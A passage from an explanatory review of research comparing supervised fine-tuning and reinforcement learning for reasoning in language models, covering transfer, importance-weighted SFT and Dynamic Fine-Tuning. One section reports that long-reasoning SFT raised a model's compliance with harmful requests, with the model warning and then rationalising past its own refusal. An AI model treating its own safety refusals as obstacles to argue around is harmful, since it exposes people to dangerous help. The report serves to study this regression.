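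| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained copy's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% RL-trained copy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |

SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics whichever model wrote the solutions, but it transferred less well to other subjects. Training on the RL-trained copy's solutions worked better than training on the larger model's, perhaps because they were closer to what the base model would already write. Adding some of Qwen3-14B's solutions helped further, but not consistently, and an equal mixture scored only 35.4 on general reasoning.

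Formatting may again explain much of the gap. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the same base model improved from 34.8% to 58.1% on a sample of this test after SFT on another model's maths solutions. If the two MMLU-Pro tests are excluded, training on the 70/30 mixture does almost as well as RL, and even training on Qwen3-14B's solutions clearly improves on the base model.

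### Matching the number of attempts

RL had trained on eight attempts per problem and SFT on only one, so Hou and colleagues also built larger SFT datasets. They compared four ways of matching the data:

- **Problems:** one correct solution to each problem, about 15,000 in total.
- **Solvable problems:** one correct solution to each problem that RL had solved at least once during training, about 10,000 in total.
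- **Correct rollouts:** as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found, about 39,000 in total.
- **All rollouts:** the same correct solutions plus about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, to match the roughly 138,000 attempts in RL training.

Dropping the problems that RL never solved improved general reasoning, even though it left less data. Matching the correct rollouts brought SFT close to RL. Matching all rollouts brought SFT on the RL-trained copy's attempts to 43.7 on general reasoning, against 43.8 for RL. A mixture with 10% of the data from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4. That is only about one standard error above RL, and each score comes from a single training run, so the result is better evidence that SFT matches RL than that it beats it. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

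The source of the data mattered more than the amount. Training on as many of Qwen3-14B's attempts as there were rollouts gave a score of 36.7, lower than the 38.7 from training on one solution per problem from the RL-trained copy.

Imitating wrong answers did no harm, even though they made up 71% of the largest dataset. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones left the general reasoning score almost unchanged, at 43.4. A mostly sound argument with a slip near the end still gives a model many good steps to imitate. Hou and colleagues used two language models to grade the reasoning in a sample of the wrong attempts. One rated it entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%.

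Part of the benefit came from the variety of rollouts rather than the extra computation. General reasoning got worse when the researchers trained repeatedly on smaller sets of rollouts, for roughly the same total number of training examples, so eight different attempts at a problem were more useful than one attempt seen eight times.

As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the best demonstrations came mainly from a model that RL had already improved on the same problems, so the model trained with SFT could learn a transferable skill from them without discovering it through its own attempts. Matching the number of training examples also leaves out the compute used for that RL run and for the search for correct solutions.

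### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more examples of rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and identified 138, including the pigeonhole principle, modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. With one solution per problem from the RL-trained copy, the dataset covered 101 methods. With eight solutions per problem, it covered 132.

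Part of this increase is automatic, because a dataset eight times as large will contain most methods about eight times as often. A more direct test compared models trained with and without the solutions that used rarer methods. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained without these solutions used rare methods 455 times, 40 in correct answers. The model trained with them used rare methods 550 times, 108 in correct answers. Demonstrating rare methods therefore made the model use them more often and more successfully, but the experiment does not show how much of the overall improvement these methods explain.

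A theorem about a simplified transformer with one attention layer gives a possible mechanism. Each question has $K$ valid methods, and ordinary prompts contain cues for all of them. One method dominates the demonstrations and the others are rare. On ordinary prompts, models trained with either SFT or RL learn to answer almost perfectly, because knowing any one method is enough. The test for transfer uses prompts with a cue for only one method, so the model must use that method.

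After RL, the chance of error on these prompts is at most of order $1/K^3$, whichever method the prompt requires. After SFT, it depends on the method's share $p$ of the demonstrations for that question:

$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} = O(K^{-3}), \qquad p \le \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

The theorem concerns large $K$, but $K = 1000$ gives a rough illustration. SFT learns a method well if that method makes up at least 14.5% of the demonstrations, and fails at least half the time if the method makes up 0.1% or less. The guarantee can therefore cover at most six methods, and drawing more solutions from the same source does not change a method's expected share. This means the theorem explains why SFT does poorly on rare methods better than it explains why more data helps.

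RL also has an easy task in this model. The transformer already associates each cue with the right answer, and training uses the exact average reward instead of an estimate from a limited number of attempts. In practice, the main difficulty is often discovering a method, but no method in this model is hard to discover.

### A fall and then a recovery

Stopping training too early can also make SFT seem to transfer badly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes (640 updates) over 20,480 maths problems, testing the model along the way. The problems came with long, correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, including its false starts and checks. The table gives average percentage scores from three training runs.

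| Test | Start | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues had found a similar pattern, which the researchers here attribute partly to short training. After eight passes, every score in the table was above its starting point.

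Part of the early fall in scores probably comes from unfinished answers, because the model seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to use the extra length. Answers to science questions averaged about 1,000 tokens before training, 23,000 after 20 updates and 9,000 at the end. In one geometry problem, an early version of the model repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but carried on until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The final version made an arithmetic error, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

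In these experiments, eight passes through 2,500 problems led to a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000, with the same batch size and number of updates. This benefit from repetition seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that new attempts are better than repeated ones. The difference may arise because a model needs several exposures to long, unfamiliar reasoning before it can benefit from more variety. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a model closely related to the one they were training, so their model may have needed less repetition.

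More training can make a model worse. With a high learning rate that never decreased, 16 passes over the training data eventually lowered scores in most subjects, including mathematics. A model may also fail to recover fully. Granite-4.1-8B, from a different model family, improved from 31.6% to 50.2% in science but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% in following instructions.

The researchers also trained the Qwen model with RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, for example 63.3% against 51.2% in science. But this RL run was probably weak. It scored only 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Huan and colleagues' run scored 55.7% from the same base model. The researchers also did not match total computation between the two methods, so the comparison does not show that SFT is generally better.

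### Reasoning, data quality and the base model

The researchers tested which features of the demonstrations mattered by varying them while keeping the training schedule the same. The table shows final percentage scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and final solution | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
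| Same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human solutions answered the same maths problems but were often short, with missing steps. Imitating them lowered every score in the table, including mathematics. A researcher who used only this dataset might have wrongly concluded that SFT cannot transfer.

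In the arithmetic game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much like in the card game used in the experiments on changed rules. Its demonstrations contain almost no mathematical knowledge beyond simple arithmetic, yet training on them improved coding and science performance more than training on ordinary maths solutions without long reasoning. This suggests that the model learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning a failed approach. Training on long programming demonstrations also improved mathematics, raising the AIME score from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for the maths demonstrations.

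The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning in demonstrations gets longer, and that more capable models do best with shorter demonstrations.

The same demonstrations helped weaker models much less. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro but fell from 58.9% to 56.2% in mathematics and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science. Its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training. In one maths problem, it found the right candidates early but only copied the wording of a check, repeating that it should check them until it ran out of space.

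Model size alone does not determine how well training transfers to other subjects. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started with weaker maths scores, and it improved by less than one point in maths after training on Countdown. A model probably needs enough knowledge of a subject before better reasoning habits can help it there.

### What fine-tuning erases

Longer training helped in these experiments, but in Jin and colleagues' card game it erased an early gain under the new rule. RL at best restored that gain.

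The difference probably comes from what the model still had to learn. In the card game, further training mainly strengthened a habit tied to the old rule. The long maths solutions contained checks and corrections that were useful in other subjects, and the model needed many passes to learn them. A fall in performance during SFT may therefore be temporary or lasting, and it is impossible to tell which from a single checkpoint.

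One loss, in refusing harmful requests, did not recover with more training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* includes a test with 300 harmful requests, in which GPT-4.1 judged whether the model fully complied. Qwen3-14B-Base complied with 20.0% of them before training and 53.7% after SFT on the long maths reasoning. After SFT on the same solutions without the long reasoning, it complied with 23.3%, so the mathematical content was not the main cause of the increase.

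After training on long reasoning, the model often began with a warning, then justified answering, for instance by calling the request educational. An automatic search for such phrases flagged 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Longer reasoning gives the search more text to match, so the figures may exaggerate the change. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it treated its own refusal as another. If so, the habit that improved its science and coding also weakened its safety behaviour.

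## Reweighting demonstrations towards higher reward

The cloning loss weights failed and successful demonstrations equally. Removing the failures, or giving better demonstrations more weight, can raise a clone's average score above that of its demonstrators, because judging the demonstrations adds information about which actions are good. Training on the remaining successes also maximises a lower bound on expected reward, the quantity that RL maximises. Importance-weighted SFT, a method from 2025, tightens this bound, and a model trained with it scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition. However, there is only weak evidence that its weights improve much on filtering, and no weighting can teach a model an action that is absent from the demonstrations.

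### The importance ratio

The obvious way to measure a model's average reward is to let it act and score the results. Someone else's recorded attempts can serve instead, if each attempt counts according to how much more or less likely the model is to make it. This factor is the importance ratio,

$$u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. The model's expected reward is then an average over that data:

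$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\,u(y)\,r(y)\,\big]$$

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives the example of a machine with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. The demonstrator pulls each equally often and gets an average reward of 0.75. For a model that pulls the right lever 90% of the time, the importance ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for right pulls and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for left pulls. Weighting the demonstrator's rewards by these ratios gives an average of 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is the average reward the model would get.

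The calculation requires the demonstrator to have some chance of taking every action the model might take. If $\mu$ gives an action zero probability, the data contains no information about that action's reward.

### Filtered imitation as a lower bound on reward

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. The two sides are equal at $u = 1$, and the gap between them grows as $u moves away from 1 in either direction. The right side is 2.10 at $u = 3$ and −0.61 at $u = 0.2$. If rewards are never negative, replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$ therefore never raises the estimate of expected reward.

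Now let a filter give reward 1 to the demonstrations it keeps and 0 to the others. Then

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\,r(y)\,(1 + \log u(y))\,\big] \;=\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + C$$

where $D^+$ is the filtered data, $c$ is the share of demonstrations that the filter keeps, and $C$ does not depend on the model. The last expectation is the SFT loss on the filtered data with its sign reversed. Minimising that loss therefore pushes up a floor under the expected reward.

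The lower bound is close to the true value only while the model stays close to the demonstrator. The table shows the calculation for the two levers.

| Chance of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (demonstrator) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.11 |

Right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one among the successes, so the bound peaks at pulling right 67% of the time, and SFT ends up there. The clone earns 0.83, more than its demonstrator. Always pulling right would earn 1, but SFT steers away from that policy because giving zero probability to the left pulls that happened to pay makes the loss infinite.

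What the bound implies about a model's ability depends on what the reward measures. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) set the reward to 1 only if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. A higher reward then means that the model matches the reference answers exactly more often, so the bound holds but gives no reason to expect the model to outperform its demonstrators.

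The idea is much older than its use on language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007) developed reward-weighted regression, which imitates past actions in proportion to the reward they earned. Pang and He's (2021) GOLD method applied importance weights to demonstrations for text generation.

### Weights that follow the model

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by measuring the model against a policy that moves with it. They introduce an auxiliary distribution $q$, which they are free to choose, and split the importance ratio into $q/\mu$ and $\pi_\theta/q$. Applying the inequality only to the second factor gives

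$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y)\, \Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\Big)\Big]$$

with the prompt $x$ left out for brevity. The bound is exact when $q$ equals the model's own policy. In training, $q$ is a slightly out-of-date copy of the model, and the only change to SFT is that each demonstration's loss gets the weight $w = q(y)/\mu(y)$. The method is importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT.

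In the two-lever example, suppose we update $q$ to match the model after each complete round of training. All weights are 1 in the first round, and the model learns to pull right 67% of the time. In the second round, right pulls have a weight of 0.67/0.5 = 1.33 and left pulls 0.67. There are twice as many right pulls, so their total weight is four times that of the left pulls, and the model moves to 80%. It reaches 89% and 94% in the next two rounds, approaching the best policy.

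Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. The demonstrator tried both levers equally often, but the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left, so left pulls must have failed more often. Dividing by $\mu$ preserves that comparison. In general, each round multiplies the model's probability of an action by the action's success rate and then rescales, which is equivalent to applying the filter again.

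This explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish where success involves no luck. A checker that accepts a solution once will accept it every time. After one round of filtering, every remaining solution has a success rate of 100%, so further rounds change nothing for a model that can fit the data exactly. On mathematics problems, any benefit from the weights must come from something the lever example leaves out, such as a model that is too small or too briefly trained to fit every demonstration.

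### Keeping the weights in range

The weight of a written solution is the product of the ratios $q/\mu$ for its tokens, so small differences compound. If $q$ gives each of a thousand tokens a probability 1% higher than $\mu$ does, the weight is about 21,000, and if each is 1% lower, it is about 1/23,000. A few demonstrations would then dominate training, and the model could collapse onto them.

Qin and Springenberg propose two remedies. Clipping keeps each token's ratio within a range, such as 0.2 to 1.8, and then limits the weight of the whole sequence. Smoothing multiplies the sum of the log ratios by a constant $k$ before taking the exponential. With $k$ equal to one over the number of tokens, the weight of 21,000 shrinks to 1.01, and with $k = 0$ the method is ordinary SFT. Both remedies make training more stable but loosen the bound somewhat.

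Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, argue against using such weights on good demonstrations. If the model is unlikely to produce a successful attempt, the ratio is near zero and the model barely learns from it, even though it may have the most to learn from such attempts. Their method gives every success its full SFT weight and uses the ratio, capped at 1, only for failures. A failure then loses influence as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Otherwise, the training objective would keep rewarding the model for making the failure even less probable, which eventually ruins the model. They agree that filtered SFT is stable and fast, but note that it keeps the model near the source of its data.

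### Twenty problems out of thirty

For their main test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. The problems came from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model with ordinary SFT. The table gives percentage scores on the 2024 AIME, on 500 competition problems and on 198 graduate-level science questions. Budget forcing makes a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop.

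| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| SFT with budget forcing | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per solution | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so 66.7% means 20 correct answers, against 17 for SFT. On the model's download page, Qin and Springenberg also report results for the first part of the 2025 AIME, which has 15 problems. There SFT scored higher, with 60.0% against 53.3% for iw-SFT. Over both years, iw-SFT got 28 answers right and SFT got 26, a difference that could easily be chance. A score of 66.7% was also not exceptional for a model of this size in 2025. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reports 81.4% for Qwen3-32B and 85.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model it introduces.

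Whether the new model outscored its demonstrator depends on which model wrote the demonstrations. Qin and Springenberg attribute the worked reasoning to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 60.0% on the same 30 problems. But they call their dataset S1.1K, and Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the reasoning in version 1.1 to DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%, well above the new model.

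The experiment also departs from the theory. Qin and Springenberg could not compute the demonstrator's probabilities, $\mu$, so they used the starting model's probabilities instead. A demonstration's weight therefore measured how much more probable it had become under the model since training began, and the lower bound no longer applies as derived.

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 problems, removed badly formatted ones and those that two smaller or similar models could already solve, and then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning. They didn't filter for correctness either, and kept wrong answers on purpose. By their own grading, 53.6% of the original solutions were correct, and 63.0% of those in version 1.1. SFT on their selection still scored 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 problems chosen at random. But SFT on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, so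 the main benefit of selection was cutting training from 394 GPU-hours to 7.

### Simulated robots with scored recordings

Robot simulators offer a cleaner test, because every recording comes with a total reward. Qin and Springenberg used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, and the version of their method designed for quality scores. This version sets several thresholds and includes a recording once for each threshold it passes. With thresholds at the top 10%, 5% and 2%, the top 2% of recordings appear three times and make up 35% of the training data, instead of the 20% they would make up if every selected recording appeared once. They could also estimate $\mu$ properly here, by first cloning all the recordings.

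The table covers three walking and hopping tasks with recordings of mixed quality, saved while an RL program was still learning. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. The last column gives the score of the best of four RL methods that learn only from recordings.

| Task | Clone of everything | Clone of the top 10% | Quality thresholds | Thresholds and iw-SFT | Best RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
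| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Hopper | 18.1 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Walker2d | 26.0 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Most of the improvement came from discarding the worst 90% of recordings. Quality thresholds added a little on two tasks. Importance weights made a clear difference only on Walker2d. Qin and Springenberg also chose a much stronger weighting and a shorter training run for Walker2d than for the other two tasks, so tuning may account for part of the gain. When the recordings came from an expert policy, all the fine-tuned versions scored about the same. In a maze task, iw-SFT scored 63.1, compared with 87.6 for the best RL method.

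The weights may matter more when good data is scarce. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to handle several objects in order. A policy cloned from partly successful recordings scored 37.0. Fine-tuning it on the top 5% of a better set raised the score to 45.6 with plain SFT, 58.2 with quality thresholds, and 61.8 with both thresholds and importance weights. Cloning the entire better set scored 62.5. The gain from adding importance weights, from 58.2 to 61.8, is smaller than the variation between training runs.

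### What a filter adds, and what it cannot

Suppose Anna and Ben each record five trips across a city. The ring road takes 60 minutes, the centre 45 and the bridge 30. Anna takes the ring road three times and each of the other routes once, for an average of 51 minutes. Ben takes the ring road twice, the centre twice and the bridge once, for an average of 48. A model that exactly clones their behaviour across all ten trips averages 49.5 minutes, which is slower than Ben's average.

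If someone deletes every trip longer than 50 minutes, three trips through the centre and two over the bridge remain. A clone trained on these five trips averages 39 minutes, which is faster than either driver's average. Counting each bridge trip twice lowers the clone's average to about 36 minutes, and keeping only the bridge trips lowers it to 30. The theorem about exact imitators still holds, with the filtered collection as the demonstrator. The improvement comes from the measured trip times, which can't be inferred from the drivers' habits or the clone's probabilities.

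A new tunnel would take 15 minutes, but neither driver has ever used it. Weights apply only to recorded trips, so none applies to the tunnel. A model might still try the tunnel because of something it learned elsewhere, but nothing in the filtered data would favour it over a dead end.

Filtering can similarly improve a model trained on its own answers. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 maths questions four times each, then fine-tuned it on the roughly 140,000 answers that a checker marked correct. Its average on five maths tests rose from 15.9% to 24.0%, compared with 18.0% after fine-tuning on reference solutions. Perfectly imitating all 400,000 answers would have reproduced the original model, so the gain depended on the checker. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, since a checker also rejects answers it cannot parse.

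Filtering can lower the average payoff if the threshold does not match the real goal. For example, suppose a bet pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 2. A demonstrator who chooses each half the time averages 1.5. If the filter keeps only payoffs above 50, only winning bets remain, so the clone always bets and averages 1. Importance weights cannot correct this, because the bound applies to the chance of passing the filter, and betting is the only way to pass.

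Weights that depend only on a model's probabilities don't show whether a demonstration is good, because an improbable solution may be either brilliant or wrong. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* lists methods that use such weights in opposite ways, both with reasonable aims. FLOW gives more weight to examples the model already finds easy, to limit forgetting, while BFT favours examples with long improbable stretches, to make the model absorb new knowledge.

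Using the starting model as the reference, as in the AIME experiment, can push the model further towards the more common answer with each round of training if the data is unfiltered. Suppose 60% of demonstrations give one answer, 40% give another, and the starting model assigns the two equal probability. The first round gives a 60/40 split. The weights are then 1.2 and 0.8, so the second round gives 69/31, and the third gives 77/23. An ordinary clone would produce these last two splits at sampling temperatures of 1/2 and 1/3. The weights therefore act like the majority vote described earlier, and also fail when most demonstrators make the same mistake.

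## Rescaling each token by the model's own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the probability the model already gives that token, so the model learns little from tokens with low probability. When answers were sampled at temperature 1, DFT improved mathematical reasoning far more than ordinary SFT did. Its lead was much smaller at a lower temperature, probably partly because DFT trains the model to put more probability on a few likely tokens, and lowering the temperature has the same effect. DFT works best where the base model is already strong, and it can fail completely on unfamiliar material.

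### From the SFT loss to DFT

Wu and colleagues, who presented DFT at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, start by rewriting SFT as if the model had generated the answers itself. Suppose the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer $y^*$ exactly and 0 for anything else. The SFT update is then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

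where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is the reward. This is a policy gradient with one extra factor, the importance ratio $1/\pi_\theta$. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of one in a thousand, that answer counts a thousand times.

Wu and colleagues regard this factor as the flaw in SFT, and cancel it by multiplying the loss by the model's probability. The probability of a whole answer is far too small for this to work directly. An answer of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, so training on it would have almost no effect. They therefore rescale each token separately:

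$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here sg, short for "stop gradient", means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The change takes one line of code, but it departs from the derivation, which weights whole answers. The difference matters because weighting whole answers left the model's average maths score almost unchanged, at 15.75% compared with 15.92% before training.

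Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, DFT increases the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT increases the sum of their logarithms. The sum of the probabilities is the average number of demonstrated tokens the model would match if it sampled one token after each demonstrated prefix, so DFT is RL with a reward of 1 for each match. But the prefixes still come from the demonstrator, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

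*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this kind of RL with actual samples. After each demonstrated prefix, the model draws 256 candidate tokens, and each candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstrated token and −0.1 if it doesn't. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average policy gradient, so these rewards are equivalent to 1.1 and 0. If the model drew its candidates at temperature 1, the average update would be exactly 1.1 times that of DFT. The paper uses a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more likely to be drawn.

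### How hard each token pushes

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss determines how hard training pushes the demonstrated token's logit upwards. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu et al., 2025) derives the size of this push for a family of losses that includes those used in SFT and DFT. For a token with probability $p$, the push is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT.

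| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In SFT, the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit is about ten times as large when the model assigns that token a probability of 0.01 as when it assigns 0.9. DFT multiplies each token's loss by this probability, which makes the gradient about nine times as large at 0.9 as at 0.01.

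Wu and colleagues argue that the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ makes SFT's gradients excessively large and its training unstable. The table does not support this, because the push under SFT cannot exceed 1. Their formula gives an answer with a probability of one in a thousand a weight of 1,000, but the model would produce that answer only once in a thousand attempts, so the two effects cancel. The factor would cause trouble for a method that estimated the average from a few of the model's own samples, which SFT does not do.

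A better argument for DFT is that it reduces the share of the total push that comes from unlikely tokens. Suppose a solution has 90 tokens with probability 0.99 and ten with probability 0.1. The ten unlikely tokens supply 91% of the total push under SFT and 50% under DFT. SFT's heavier weighting is appropriate if those ten tokens are essential steps, but if they are just another writer's choice of words, most of the push goes toward changing the model's style.

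DFT also reduces the total push, in this example by a factor of about five, as a lower learning rate would. But the relative weights of the tokens seem to matter more than their overall size. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DFT with normalised weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average maths score was 35.8% with normalisation within each batch and 37.5% with normalisation within each solution, compared with 35.9% for ordinary DFT and 23.5% for SFT.

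### Results in mathematics

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. They tested each model on five sets of problems, sampling 16 answers per problem at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was 15.92% before fine-tuning, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On the other four models, DFT beat SFT by 1.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

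SFT made some models worse on the hardest problems. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT instead raised it to 8.56%. In programming, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval test from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

None of these models outscored its demonstrators, since the demonstrations are reference solutions that should nearly always be correct. The results concern how much a model gains from demonstrations that are much better than its own solutions.

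Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the average for the same prompt, reached 32.00%, and PPO reached 28.66%. DFT on the demonstrations nearly matched GRPO. DFT on the model's own answers did better, at 35.43%, but a checker first removed the wrong answers, so this version also used a reward. The comparison covers one small model, and the GRPO run used only four attempts per question, half as many as in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

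### Sharpening built into training

Suppose that, after some prefix, 60% of demonstrators write one token and 40% write another. A model that matches these frequencies would predict the demonstrated token correctly 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always predicts the more common token would be right 60% of the time. SFT favours matching the frequencies, while DFT favours always predicting the more common token because DFT maximises the number of correct predictions.

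Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove a version of this result. They divide training into rounds, fix the weights at the start of each round, and assume that the model then reaches the best possible solution. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the demonstrators' and rescales them, so after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(v) \;\propto\; p_0(v)\; p_{\text{data}}(v)^k$$

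where $p_0(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $p_{\text{data}}(v)$ is its frequency in the demonstrations. As $k$ grows, all the probability moves to the most common demonstrated token, provided that one token is the most common and the original model did not rule it out.

If the original model assigns equal probability to all tokens, $k$ rounds have the same effect as sampling an exact imitator at temperature $1/k$, as in the earlier example of importance weights on unfiltered data. DFT therefore resembles a majority vote built into training, and is likewise vulnerable to mistakes that the demonstrators share.

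Real training takes small steps, and most long prefixes appear in it only once, so the proof describes a tendency, not the exact result. Measurements still agree with it. Hu and colleagues found that DFT quickly made the model put much more probability on its top choice and moved it further from the original model than SFT did. Wu and colleagues found that DFT increased both the number of demonstrated tokens with very high probabilities and the number with very low ones. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, which a writer can often vary without changing the mathematics.

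### Tests at lower temperatures

Sampling at temperature 1 favours a sharpened model, because a long solution offers many chances to pick an unlikely token by accident and DFT has already removed many of them. Hu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, choosing only among the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. They used the same five problem sets, with eight answers per problem. In the table, the rows for temperature 1 come from Wu and colleagues and the others from Hu and colleagues.

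| Model and method of testing | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, temperature 1 | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, temperature 0.7 | 21.5 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, vote among eight answers | 27.0 | 33.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 0.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vote among eight answers | 44.1 | 42.2 | 38.0 |

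DFT's lead over SFT fell from about 14 points to 3.7 on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger one. With voting over the eight answers to each question, SFT was ahead on both models. One would expect this if DFT's main benefit were a vote inside the model, since a second vote would then add less.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, because Hu and colleagues also trained on a tenth as many problems with a lower learning rate. But even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher in their tests than in those of Wu and colleagues. That gap must come from the sampling settings, the prompt or the marking, and it is nearly as large as the lead DFT had at temperature 1. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT led SFT by 5.7 points at temperature 0.7 and by 3.6 after voting, but both methods left the model slightly or substantially worse than before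 training.

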